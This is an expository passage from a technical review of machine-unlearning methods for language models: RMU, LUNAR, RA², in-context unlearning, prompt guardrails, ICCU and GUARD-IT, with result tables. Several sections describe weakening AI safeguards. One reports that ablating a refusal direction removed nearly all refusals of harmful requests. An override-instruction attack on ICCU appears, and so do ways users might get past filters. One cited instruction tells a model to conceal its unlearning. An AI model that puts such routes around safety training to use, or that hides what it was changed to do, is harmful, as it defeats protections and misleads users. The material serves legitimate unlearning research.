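Adaptive RMU, which Dang, Pham and colleagues propose as a fix, replaces the scale c with β times the length of each text's state in the original model. With β at 5, a state of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and a state of length 20 gets a target of length 100. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU reduced accuracy by 15.6 percentage points more than RMU did on WMDP-Bio and by 9.6 points more on WMDP-Cyber.

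The gain was smaller at layer 7, where RMU already worked. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 23.7% with Adaptive RMU and 28.8% with RMU, and on WMDP-Cyber it was 26.5% and 28.8%. The extra suppression also lowered MMLU accuracy, from 56.8% with RMU to 55.0% with Adaptive RMU. The main advantage of Adaptive RMU seems to be that developers can try different layers without searching for a new scale at each one, though they still have to choose β by trial and error.

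### LUNAR: redirecting toward a refusal

RMU sends the later layers a state they rarely or never receive in normal use. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, instead use states that already lead the model to say it can't answer. They compute a difference in means,

r = average state on reference prompts − average state on the forget set.

The reference prompts can be harmful requests that the model refuses. For a model without safety training, they can be questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country with a nonsense name.

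The loss again has two parts. It measures the distance from the new state to the original state plus r for forget-set text, and to the original state alone for retain-set text. RMU replaces the whole state with a fixed vector, whereas LUNAR adds r to the original state, which is presumably why LUNAR's refusals can still mention the person or company in the question.

LUNAR usually trains just one matrix, the down-projection in a single layer. Each layer contains a small network that expands the hidden state, transforms it and compresses it back to its original size, and the down-projection does the compressing. Shen and colleagues chose this matrix because earlier research suggests that these networks store facts. To pick the layer, they generate replies and look for those most similar to an apology for lacking the information and least similar to a refusal on grounds of harm. To save memory,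 they can train the matrix through a small add-on, which they then merge into the weights so that nobody can remove it.

The down-projection has no nonlinear step, so the training problem has an exact solution:

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀA.

Each row of H is the matrix's input for one token from the forget set or retain set, and the corresponding row of A is the output the matrix should produce. The term λI keeps the inverse stable. Inverting a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so in practice the paper uses gradient descent and cites the formula as a guarantee that training converges.

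Suppose the matrix's inputs are (5, 1) for the question about Rehak and (0, 1) for the one about the other author. The shift from answering to abstaining is (−3, 1). Adding (−0.6, 0.2) to the first row of the matrix changes the first output by 5 × (−0.6, 0.2) = (−3, 1) and leaves the second unchanged. Nullify computes much the same correction for each query, whereas LUNAR stores it in the weights. The formula guarantees the best available compromise, but that compromise may still be poor. If the two questions had nearly identical inputs, no matrix could change one output that much without changing the other.

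Shen and colleagues compared LUNAR with other training methods on PISTOL and TOFU. Their deviation score combines failures on the forget set and the retain set:

100 × √(forget ROUGE-1² + (1 − retain ROUGE-1)²).

ROUGE-1 counts matching words in any order. A score of 0 means the model repeats nothing from the forget-set answers and everything from the retain-set answers. The DPO method in the table trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer.

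| Method | PISTOL, Llama-2-7B | PISTOL, Gemma-7B | PISTOL, Qwen2-7B | TOFU, Llama-2-7B | TOFU, Gemma-7B | TOFU, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 34.1 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 57.6 | 32.7 | 40.7 | 49.6 | 27.5 |
| Gradient difference | 54.9 | 35.5 | 30.6 | 37.2 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| NPO | 39.8 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 33.4 | 44.4 | 26.7 |
| DPO | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 15.2 | 20.2 | 60.7 |
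| LUNAR | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 14.3 |

LUNAR has the best score in every column, though its lead over DPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B is tiny. But the reference model scores badly throughout, because its guesses share some words with the true answers. A model therefore gets a better deviation score by refusing than by matching the reference model. LUNAR's advantage on the retain set or in the wording of its replies may be real, but these scores don't show that it is closer than the other methods to a model without the knowledge.

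LUNAR also worked on individual facts from the models' original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Forget-set ROUGE-1 was 0 on all three models. Retain-set ROUGE-1 was about 0.98 on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B and 0.86 on Gemma-7B.

Shen and colleagues tried to reverse LUNAR by subtracting r from the redirected states. This didn't restore the answers, whereas removing a vector added at inference would. ROUGE-1 on PISTOL's forget set was 0 for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and 0.16 for Qwen2-7B. Gibberish would also score 0, so this shows only that the obvious way of reversing LUNAR fails.

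### What the user sees

Shen and colleagues asked several versions of Llama-2-7B for the effective date of a contract between two invented companies. The true date was 06-02-1998. The model trained with NPO gave a date in 2019, and the one trained with gradient ascent gave one in 2007. The model trained with LUNAR replied that it couldn't determine the date and named both companies. The reference model also made up a date, 05-09-2002, even though Shen and colleagues say they aim to imitate a retrained model that says it can't answer.

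A random target can produce much worse replies. After RMU training, Zephyr-7B responded to one prompt that mentioned biosecurity with "This is a saaaa". A user can't tell from this whether the model is declining to answer or has broken down. A clear refusal is better for most products, even though it reveals that knowledge was suppressed. An invented date hides the suppression but could mislead a user who believes the date.

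### How RMU compares with newer methods

RMU's reputation for doing little damage comes largely from results on Zephyr-7B. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran RMU ten times on that model. Average accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.6% on WMDP-Bio and from 44.0% to 26.6% on WMDP-Cyber, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 56.5%. RMU did much worse on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, where MMLU fell from 72.9% to 57.3% and accuracy on WMDP-Bio was still 36.3%.

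In other 2026 comparisons, RMU performs close to the newer methods on WMDP. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the best new combination scored 0.674 for overall balance of forgetting and utility on Zephyr-7B, just behind RMU's published 0.677. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method with lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU than RMU on both Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, which is larger than most models in this field. Each paper introduces the method it compares with RMU, so small leads over RMU deserve some caution.

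The evidence for RMU is weaker on tests built around particular texts or people. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports that its own method beat RMU and the other unlearning methods it tested on TOFU's combined score, using a 1-billion-parameter model. TOFU should be difficult for RMU because the forget and retain sets contain the same kinds of questions about the same kinds of people. On WMDP, the retain set looks nothing like the hazardous text, so the trained layers can learn to distinguish the two more easily.

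Ling and colleagues' results on the Harry Potter books in MUSE were mixed. RMU reduced the question-answering score on the forget set from 59.4 to 26.9, close to the reference model's 29.2, but the retain-set score also fell, from 66.9 to 53.2. On the membership inference test, where 0 is ideal, the score went from −57.5 to −61.9, so RMU made it no harder to tell that the books had been in the training data.

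### Damage to harmless questions near the topic

Most MMLU questions have nothing to do with the suppressed topic, so the benchmark can miss damage close to that topic. Ling and colleagues asked the RMU model which pigment makes plants green, and it correctly answered chlorophyll. When they put a preface about a biosecurity review before the same question, the model replied with the gibberish quoted above.

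Ling and colleagues measured this in several ways. One test inserts hazardous terms or other content related to what the model should forget into an MMLU question, and another puts a WMDP question before an MMLU question. Both score only the answer to the harmless question. The table shows accuracy in percent on Zephyr-7B. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with adversarial training, meant to make the suppression harder to undo, and RA² is their method.

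| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | Ordinary MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 26.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 28.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 29.2 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

After a WMDP question, the RMU model answers harmless questions only slightly better than chance. RMU-LAT does even worse, although it has the highest ordinary MMLU score of the three unlearned models. A developer who tested only on WMDP and ordinary MMLU would miss this loss of accuracy.

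The choice of retain set may be part of the reason. WikiText contains few harmless questions closely related to hazardous material, so training does little to preserve the model's behaviour on them. Ling and colleagues emphasise the random target towards which RMU pushes the hidden states. This target can be far from any state that ordinary text produces, and the later layers can't use it to answer even a harmless question.

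### Retain-Anchored Attraction

RA², short for Retain-Anchored Attraction, moves forget-set states toward states that ordinary text already produces. The method collects hidden states from retain-set tokens and selects 5,000 that are well spread out, called anchors. For each forget-set token, it finds the three nearest anchors and gives more weight to the closer ones. If d_j is the distance from the token's state h to anchor r_j, the weight is

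w_j = exp(−d_j/τ) ÷ (sum of exp(−d_k/τ) over the three anchors),

where τ controls how strongly the closest anchor dominates. Training then reduces the weighted sum of 1 − cos(h, r_j), which turns the state toward those anchors. On Zephyr-7B this happens at layer 7. A retain loss at layer 8 keeps ordinary text close to its original states, and the anchors change gradually as training processes more retain-set text.

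For a token in a passage on dangerous viruses, RMU would move the state toward the same random vector it uses for every other forget-set token. RA² might move it toward the states of similar words in Wikipedia articles. After RA², the state no longer leads to the hazardous answer, but the later layers can still use it to write sensible text.

The strongest evidence for this explanation is an ablation in which Ling and colleagues pushed states away from the anchors instead of toward them. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was almost the same as with the standard method (29.5% compared with 29.3%), and accuracy on ordinary MMLU was slightly higher. But accuracy on harmless questions after a WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%, so the direction of the push matters even when results on the usual tests are similar.

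Using 512 anchors instead of 5,000 reduced accuracy on harmless questions asked after a WMDP question to 37.7%, though suppression was about as strong. Training Zephyr-7B with RA² took around 5 minutes, compared with about a minute and a half with RMU.

RA² reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy after a WMDP question was 14 points below the original model's, and direct suppression was slightly weaker than with RMU. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 73.0% to 50.6% with RA² and to 44.5% with RMU.

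### Side effects of the target direction

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when the target direction has a meaning. Their hypothesis was that training hidden states toward a concept such as truthfulness would suppress the forget set and also change the model's behaviour elsewhere. To find a direction, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish two sets of prompts and used its weights as the vector. They then trained the model in one of two ways:

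- Representational Addition moves each forget-set state from its original position along the concept's direction.
- Representational Ablation takes out the part of each forget-set state that lies along that direction.

The forget set was WMDP's hazardous text, and the retain set was WikiText. Representational Addition with a direction toward truthfulness reduced Zephyr-7B's average WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 28.2%. It also raised the model's score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.0% to 62.3%. A random direction reduced WMDP accuracy slightly more but raised the TruthfulQA score only to 55.9%.

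Other directions did obvious harm. After training with a direction toward positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B correctly identified 43.9% of negative reviews, down from 82.5%. Training Llama-3-8B with a direction from harmless requests toward harmful ones raised its refusal rate on harmless test instructions from 3.8% to 100%. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, since multiple-choice scoring doesn't depend on the text the model writes. Representational Ablation on the same direction reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. An attempt to suppress dangerous knowledge could therefore remove a model's other safety training.

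Other methods that use a refusal direction, such as LUNAR, may also cause blanket refusals, though these results don't show that LUNAR does. The LUNAR tests used questions in the retain set, while Dang, Nguyen and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which give the model no examples of instructions it should follow.

Training can also appear to improve a model's abilities. Zephyr-7B named the correct capital 24.6% of the time when the prompt contained a country but didn't explain the task. After training with a direction for the country-to-capital task, its accuracy rose to 69.0%. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues say that this left unrelated tasks unaffected, but accuracy fell from 6.1% to 0% on antonyms and from 12.7% to 9.5% on matching people to languages. Larger gains could also weaken the suppression of unwanted knowledge. A direction taken from worked arithmetic examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's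 score on a maths test from 10.1% to 47.2%, but WMDP accuracy fell only from 64.4% to 41.6%, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 13 points.

Random directions aren't always harmless either. One Mistral-7B model trained with a random target failed to give either of the two permitted labels for 93.2% of positive reviews, while the original model always gave one. This happened even though a random direction should be almost unrelated to any particular concept. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with a given concept direction is below 0.05 about 99% of the time.

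Dang, Nguyen and colleagues also added the truthfulness vector to hidden states at inference, without training. This changed truthfulness in the same way, but it didn't selectively suppress hazardous knowledge. As they increased the vector's strength, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed about the same or fell together.

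## Suppressing knowledge through the prompt

Steering and retraining both require access to a model's internals. A company that rents a model through an API that only takes in and returns text doesn't have that access, but it controls what the model reads. It can add examples, an instruction or a set of rules to each user's question.

The weights still hold the fact, so anyone who can query the model without the added text gets it back.

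### Examples with changed labels

A language model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, use this to cancel out individual training examples. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to label film reviews, and a customer asks for the deletion of her review, "The ending made me laugh", which had the label "positive". The prompt could then contain these four lines:

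> "The ending made me laugh." Sentiment: negative
>
> "I left after ten minutes." Sentiment: negative
>
> "Great songs and a clever script." Sentiment: positive
>
> "The ending made me laugh." Sentiment:

The first line is the deleted review with its label changed. The next two are training examples with their correct labels, and the last is the query. Training on the deleted review might have made the model 99% sure that the review is positive, while a model that never saw it would be 90% sure. The changed label should pull the model's confidence down toward 90%. The correct examples are meant to keep the changed label from pushing the confidence too far down and making the model worse at labelling other reviews.

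To measure success, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether an attacker could distinguish a treated model from one that never saw the forget set. They fine-tuned ten models on random subsets of the data, so that some had seen a given forget set and others hadn't, and applied the method to the ones that had. They then compared the models' losses on the forget set. (The loss is low when a model gives the correct label a high probability.) Their statistic is

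Λ = product over the forget set of p_treated(loss) ÷ p_unseen(loss),

where p_treated describes how likely that loss is among treated models and p_unseen how likely it is among models that never saw the example. If each of two losses is half as likely among the treated models, Λ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the attacker would guess that the model never saw the examples. If Λ is close to 1, the attacker can't tell.

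The forget sets contained 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples from news articles, film and product reviews, and SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that their method did about as well as methods that change the weights, and sometimes better. It also needed less memory, since with Llama-2-7B it ran on a 32 GB graphics card, while gradient ascent needed an 80 GB one. They suggest using it as a patch until the developer can update or retrain the model.

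Two earlier studies they cite gave some reason to doubt that suppressing knowledge through the prompt would work. One found that correct labels in the prompt hardly matter for classification, and the other found that only larger models follow flipped labels. The deleted review may be an easier case, because the same text appears twice in the prompt and the model can copy the label from the first appearance.

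The method doesn't transfer directly to facts such as Rehak's birthplace. A sentiment label, unlike "Trieste", has one obvious alternative, and the developer only wants to lower the model's confidence in the label a little. If the prompt says that Rehak was born in Ghent, the model may repeat that, while a reference model would guess from a wide range of cities. The developer would also need an example for each fact, and would have to either include all 400 questions about twenty TOFU authors in every prompt or select from them for each query. The SQuAD results don't show whether the method can suppress remembered facts, because each SQuAD question comes with a passage where the model can read the answer.

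Turani and colleagues used TOFU to test a variant that rewrites forget-set examples as generic text and puts them in the prompt. With the 1-billion-parameter model and the 1% forget set, adding the examples left Mem at 0.07 and reduced utility from 0.60 to 0.47. This is discouraging for using examples to suppress facts, though the experiment didn't directly test changed labels.

### A plain instruction

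The simplest method is to tell the model not to use what it knows. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark about the Harry Potter books to compare this with fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to forget the books, using text in which they replaced names and terms from the series with neutral ones. Thaker and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added one generic instruction, which told the model to answer "as if you never knew about it" and not to tell anyone that it had unlearned anything. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 300 questions for familiarity with the books, from 0 to 5.

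The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it further. Llama-2-13B with the instruction did better than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 with the instruction did better than every Llama-2 model, fine-tuned or not. As Thaker and colleagues acknowledge, comparing models of different sizes isn't a fair test of prompting against fine-tuning. GPT-4 was also judging its own answers. The trend with size is still believable, because prompting relies entirely on the model's ability to follow an odd instruction.

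The same instruction also affected answers to questions unrelated to Harry Potter. The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, 120 steps | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy | 74.4% | 72.4% | 63.9% |
| ARC-challenge | 44.0% | 41.4% | 45.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| HellaSwag | 57.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |

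HellaSwag has four options per question, so the model did worse with the instruction than it would have by guessing. Thaker and colleagues suggest that these models are very sensitive to how a question is asked. An operator who adds an instruction to every prompt therefore risks worse answers to every query, which is a good reason to add it only to relevant ones.

Thaker and colleagues found that the instruction didn't change the model's responses on TOFU at all. They don't say why, but the fine-tuned model had generally memorized the answers word for word, and fine-tuning may have taught it to give those answers whatever else the prompt contained.

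They switched to checking each answer after the model had written it. A second model judged whether the answer contained information about anyone on a list of authors, and the software withheld it if so. With GPT-4 as the checker, the system withheld between 92% and 98% of forget-set answers, depending on the size of the set, and answered over 99% of the other questions correctly. Llama-2-7B was a poor checker. With ten authors on the list, it blocked so many answers that only 10% of retain-set questions still got a correct one. A simple search for the authors' names did about as well as GPT-4.

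### ICCU: rules that a model writes

A list of names is enough for TOFU, but nobody can list every phrase that belongs to biosecurity. Developers also have to deal with new deletion requests for as long as a model is in use. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU* (short for In-Context Continual Unlearning), have a model summarize each batch of requests as a set of readable rules:

1. A separate embedding model turns each forget-set example into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together.
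2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups and computes each group's average, or centroid.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes one rule describing what the requests have in common. A rule from WMDP's biology questions covers requests for detailed instructions for making hazardous chemical or biological agents.
4. The software stores the rule with its centroid and discards the examples.

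Rules from later requests join the same collection. Their order makes no difference, and the developer can reverse a request by deleting its rules.

When a query x arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector e of length 1. The software then computes the distance to the nearest centroid c, also scaled to length 1,

d(x) = 1 − e · c.

If the distance is above a threshold, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the software retrieves the three nearest rules and uses them in one of two ways. One is as a filter, where the software gives the model the query and the rules and asks only for a yes or no on whether any rule matches. If one does, the user gets a refusal; otherwise, the software calls the model again for an answer.

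The other version uses one fewer call by putting the rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions before a user's question. The model gives its verdict and an answer in the same reply, and is told to write the answer as if there were no rules. If the verdict is yes, the software discards the answer and shows "I don't know." The model may well write "Trieste" when asked where Rehak was born, but the user never sees it. Pan and Wang had found that checking the rules and answering the question interfered with each other when the model had to check first and then refuse or answer accordingly. One weakness is that the software shows the answer if it can't read the verdict.

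This design could also compromise privacy. A rule that recognizes questions about Rehak would presumably have to name him, so the collection of rules could end up as a list of people who asked to be forgotten, even though Pan and Wang say that nobody can recover the original examples from the rules and centroids.

### How well ICCU works

The table shows the percentage of questions refused on WMDP, where refusal is the aim, and on MMLU, where it is a mistake. The prompted filter, adapted from Thaker and colleagues, prompts a model to judge whether a question is about topics such as biology or computer science, and then whether it would suit a college exam. It refuses questions that are on those topics but would not suit a college exam.

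| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompted filter | 47.0 | 59.6 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, ICCU | 96.0 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted filter | 39.5 | 63.7 | 32.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, ICCU | 96.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |

ICCU performs far better, refusing over 93% of questions on each WMDP subject and less than 4% of those on MMLU. The comparison on chemistry isn't quite fair, because the prompted filter's questions never mention chemistry.

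The bigger problem is that Pan and Wang seem to have built ICCU's rules from the same questions they used for testing, which the original RMU experiments avoided. ICCU's three WMDP forget sets contained 1,273, 1,987 and 408 examples, exactly the numbers of questions in the benchmark. Pan and Wang also used these examples to set the threshold, at a distance that lets at least 95% of each forget set through to the rule check. ICCU's refusal rates show that it recognizes the questions behind its rules, but they are much weaker evidence that it would recognize new questions on the same subjects. Pan and Wang tested paraphrased questions only on TOFU.

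The rules also matter less than the design suggests. When Pan and Wang removed them and refused every query close to a centroid, Llama-3-8B refused over 98% of questions on each WMDP subject and 5.0% on MMLU. Restoring the rules lowered the MMLU figure to 3.1% but also lost a few correct refusals. When they kept the rules and removed the distance check, refusals on MMLU rose to 27.4%. So the centroids do most of the detection, and the rules prevent some refusals of harmless questions that lie near a centroid. The threshold may not come entirely from the forget set. In most of the paper's WMDP tests with other embedding models and numbers of groups, the distance check alone refused exactly 5.0% of MMLU questions, which would be a strange coincidence unless MMLU had helped to set the threshold.

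Pan and Wang also compared ICCU's accuracy with that of training methods, applying the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry requests in turn. WMDP accuracy fell to near 25%, which follows almost automatically from the refusals because the software picks one of the four options at random when a question matches a rule. Qwen3-14B originally got 79.6% of the biology questions right. With 96% of them refused, its expected accuracy is 0.96 × 25% + 0.04 × 79.6% = 27.2%, close to the 27.1% that the filter version scored.

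The MMLU results are more informative. Qwen3-14B scored 74.7% originally and 73.1% with ICCU's filter. It scored 59.9% after RMU, 61.2% after LUNAR and 61.9% after O³, a training method designed for repeated requests. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and LUNAR fell almost to chance after the three requests, while ICCU lost at most about two points. Training three times in a row is a harsh test for methods designed for a single request, but ICCU is meant for repeated requests, and avoiding the damage is a real advantage.

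On TOFU, ICCU refused between 92.5% and 97.5% of forget-set questions. It also refused about 8% of retain-set questions for the 1% split, but most of these refusals were correct. TOFU's forget sets are nested, and Pan and Wang had activated the rules for all three, so the 10% request also covered 18 of the 198 authors (9%) in the 1% split's retain set. The retain set for the 10% split has no such overlap, and ICCU refused less than 1% of its questions.

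With ICCU's rules in the system prompt, forget-set ROUGE-L was between 0.02 and 0.06. Models that had never seen the authors scored between 0.15 and 0.19. Like LUNAR, ICCU pushes the score below that range, so it hides the answers but doesn't behave like a model without the knowledge.

Pan and Wang also ran a longer test with 20 requests covering five authors each. Refusal rates for earlier requests changed by at most two percentage points as later ones arrived, and the system refused no more than 5% of questions about 100 other authors. By the end it had 400 rules, four per author, each standing in for about five questions, so it still kept a fairly detailed record of what it was supposed to forget.

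An obvious attack on any method that relies on a prompt is to tell the model to ignore its instructions. Pan and Wang put such a command before each forget-set question, and ICCU still refused at least 95% of the questions. The embedding and the rules pick up what a question is about, which the command doesn't change.

### Corrupting the question

A language model first looks up a vector, or embedding, for each token in a prompt. Turani and colleagues explain that ECO, a 2024 method named for "embedding-corrupted prompts", uses a classifier to flag prompts about the forget set and then corrupts their embeddings before the remaining layers process them. For example, if the vector for "Rehak" were (2, 1), the corruption might change it to (2.9, −0.4), which may not correspond to any name the model has learned. The remaining layers would then have to answer a question that doesn't identify anyone.

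This method is partway between prompting and representation engineering. It leaves the weights and the user's text unchanged, but the operator needs access to the model's input vectors, which an ordinary text API doesn't provide.

Turani and colleagues tested ECO and several other methods that don't change the model's weights on TOFU. The table shows Mem scores, for which the target is the reference model's score. The retrieval method edits an external database so that the text it adds to the prompt no longer supports the forgotten answer.

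| Method | 1B, 1% set | 3B, 1% set | 8B, 1% set | 1B, 5% set | 3B, 5% set | 8B, 5% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before intervention | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Reference model | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Generic examples in prompt | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edited retrieval database | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| ECO | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
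| Gated refusal instruction | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gated steering (GUARD-IT) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

ECO had a larger effect than the methods that add examples or edit a database, but it was still far from the reference, and its effect shrank as the models grew. It also lowered the smallest model's utility from 0.60 to 0.50 on the 1% set and to 0.42 on the 5% set. Turani and colleagues developed GUARD-IT themselves, so it would be useful for ECO's developers to repeat the comparison with their own settings.

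### The gated refusal instruction

The refusal instruction in the table is a control designed to separate the effect of GUARD-IT's gate from that of steering. The gate selects queries by comparing each one with groups of forget-set examples. The control uses the same gate, but instead of steering the model, it adds a message instructing the model to refuse, reveal nothing related to the question and reply only with a short apology.

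Steering gives a far higher Mem than the instruction at every model size. On the 1-billion-parameter model, steering also has better forget-quality scores. On the 1% set, it passes the 0.05 threshold with a p-value of 0.77, while the instruction fails with 0.003. Both fail on the 5% set, although steering comes much closer. Turani and colleagues treat this difference as what separates a guardrail from effective unlearning.

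They assume that the instructed model withheld its answers. The ROUGE score on the 1% set already made that doubtful, and the 5% set allows a rough estimate of how often the model refused. The gate detected 86% of the questions in the 5% set. If the model had refused all of those, ROUGE-L could hardly have been much above 0.14, the share of questions that the gate missed. It was 0.72, down from between 0.86 and 0.90 without the instruction. If a refusal scores about zero and the other answers were as good as before, the model refused at most a fifth of the questions.

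This fits with Thaker and colleagues' result on TOFU, where a one-line instruction made no difference. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark may be bad at following such instructions. ICCU's filter avoids this problem on TOFU by judging queries with a model that lacks this fine-tuning. TOFU may therefore be a misleading guide to how well instructions work on a commercial assistant trained to obey a system prompt.

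We can't tell from Mem which of these happened. In the example with made-up probabilities at the start of this reference, a model whose most likely reply was always a refusal still had a Mem of about 0.2. We would expect a low Mem both from a model that refuses every question and from one that ignores the instruction.

No model in the control had more than 8 billion parameters, and ICCU's largest had 14 billion. GPT-4, which was tested on Harry Potter, is much larger, but it is several generations old, and the test concerned a famous book series instead of facts about individuals. Larger models would probably obey a refusal instruction more often, but none of these 2026 experiments tests that.

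### What a user of a closed service can see

A more basic objection to the comparison is that Mem depends on the probability the model gives to the true answer, while a user of a closed service normally sees only text. Thaker and colleagues made this argument in 2024, accepting that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical test but pointing out that an ordinary user doesn't have a retrained model to compare with the one behind the API. If the developer has already published the original weights, changing the model now can't remove the data from the published copies. Fine-tuning also hasn't conclusively proved harder to undo than a prompt or a filter.

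How far this answers Turani and colleagues depends on the service. If it samples its replies, a user can repeat the question until the hidden answer appears. Some services also report token probabilities or let the user write the start of the reply, and either could expose an answer that the model usually declines to give. In these cases, Mem measures something that matters to users.

It matters much less when software replaces the reply with a fixed sentence, as ICCU does. The model may assign almost all the probability to "Trieste", but the user never sees that answer on a query that ICCU refuses. Mem would be very low if computed from the model, even though the text that the service returns would show successful suppression. The refusal instruction in Turani and colleagues' control is a weaker guardrail because the model may not follow it, so its result shouldn't count against filters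 in general.

Steering doesn't remove the fact either, and Turani and colleagues recommend GUARD-IT only for services that keep their weights private. Its high Mem is good evidence that the steered model behaves more like the reference model, which may matter to an auditor. A test of whether users can get the answer should score repeated samples of the text they receive.

Thaker and colleagues' defence of guardrails also depends on the assumption that users ask ordinary questions about the forbidden material and don't design queries to get past the filter or adapt them to earlier replies. A user who rephrases a question after a refusal already violates that assumption.

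## Deciding which queries to act on

Steering needs a way to leave unrelated questions alone. Nullify's projector does this implicitly by mapping retain-set states to nearly zero, but a fixed vector changes every state it is added to. To measure the damage, Turani and colleagues averaged the hidden states of TOFU's whole forget set into one vector and applied it to every input. On Llama-3.2-1B, model utility fell from 0.60 to 0.00 with both the 1% and the 5% forget sets. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.67 to 0.52 with the 1% set and to 0.54 with the 5% set.

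One very low score is enough to produce a utility of 0.00, but the text also became much less coherent. On a classifier's scale from 0 (gibberish) to 1 (clean), the 1B model's forget-set answers fell from 0.90 to 0.40 on the 1% set and from 0.86 to 0.13 on the 5% set.

This experiment removed both the gate and the division of the forget set into clusters. The gate is very probably what protects utility, since utility also falls when the clusters are kept but the gate's threshold is very low.

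### How GUARD-IT works

The full method is GUARD-IT. It needs no training, only a preparation phase that took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one GPU:

1. As in ICCU, a separate encoder turns each forget-set example into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups, each with a centroid. The encoder here is a small model with 22 million parameters, built for semantic search.
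2. The language model processes the examples in each group. The software averages the hidden states at one layer over all tokens and examples, and stores the result with the centroid.
3. The software computes one such average for the whole retain set.

To choose the number of groups, the software tries several and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score. For one example, this is

(b − a) ÷ max(a, b),

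where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart. This gave two groups for TOFU's 1% set and ten for the 5% set. Keeping separate averages should avoid the problem that Orsingher and colleagues described with large forget sets.

When a query x arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector e(x). The gate selects every group j whose centroid c_j satisfies

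cos(c_j, e(x)) ≥ 0.55.

If no group qualifies, the model answers as usual. Otherwise the software averages the stored states of the selected groups to get p, and removes the part of p that lies along the retain-set average r:

v = p − (p · r ÷ ‖r‖²) r.

It then rescales v to the typical length of a hidden state, written v̂, and changes the query's state h to

h′ = (h − αv̂) × ‖h‖ ÷ ‖h − αv̂‖.

The last factor restores the original length, so the state only rotates. Turani and colleagues wanted this because changes in length can disrupt later layers.

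Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with p = (3, 4) and r = (0, 5). Removing the part of p along r, which is (0, 4), leaves v = (3, 0). If hidden states typically have length 5, v̂ is (5, 0). Suppose a query about Rehak has the state (4, 3) and the strength α is 0.2, the setting for the two smaller Llama models. Subtracting αv̂ = (1, 0) gives (3, 3), which has length 4.24, and scaling it back to length 5 gives about (3.54, 3.54).

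Using a plain difference between p and r, without removing the shared part, gave nearly the same suppression and utility, though the 1B and 3B models' text broke down at lower steering strengths. The choice of layer mattered more. The best layer was about a quarter of the way through the layers, for example layer 4 of 16 in the 1B model.

### Results on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

Turani and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of Mem and utility. The table gives this mean for the Llama models, with the fluency of the forget-set answers in brackets. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own outputs, adjusted to make the forgotten answers less likely. CEU is also a training method.

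| Method | 1B, 1% set | 3B, 1% set | 8B, 1% set | 1B, 5% set | 3B, 5% set | 8B, 5% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.61 (0.92) | 0.64 (0.92) | 0.62 (0.92) | 0.63 (0.92) | 0.66 (0.92) | 0.64 (0.90) |
| UNDIAL | 0.53 (0.93) | 0.14 (0.89) | 0.57 (0.84) | 0.57 (0.81) | 0.64 (0.84) | 0.64 (0.85) |
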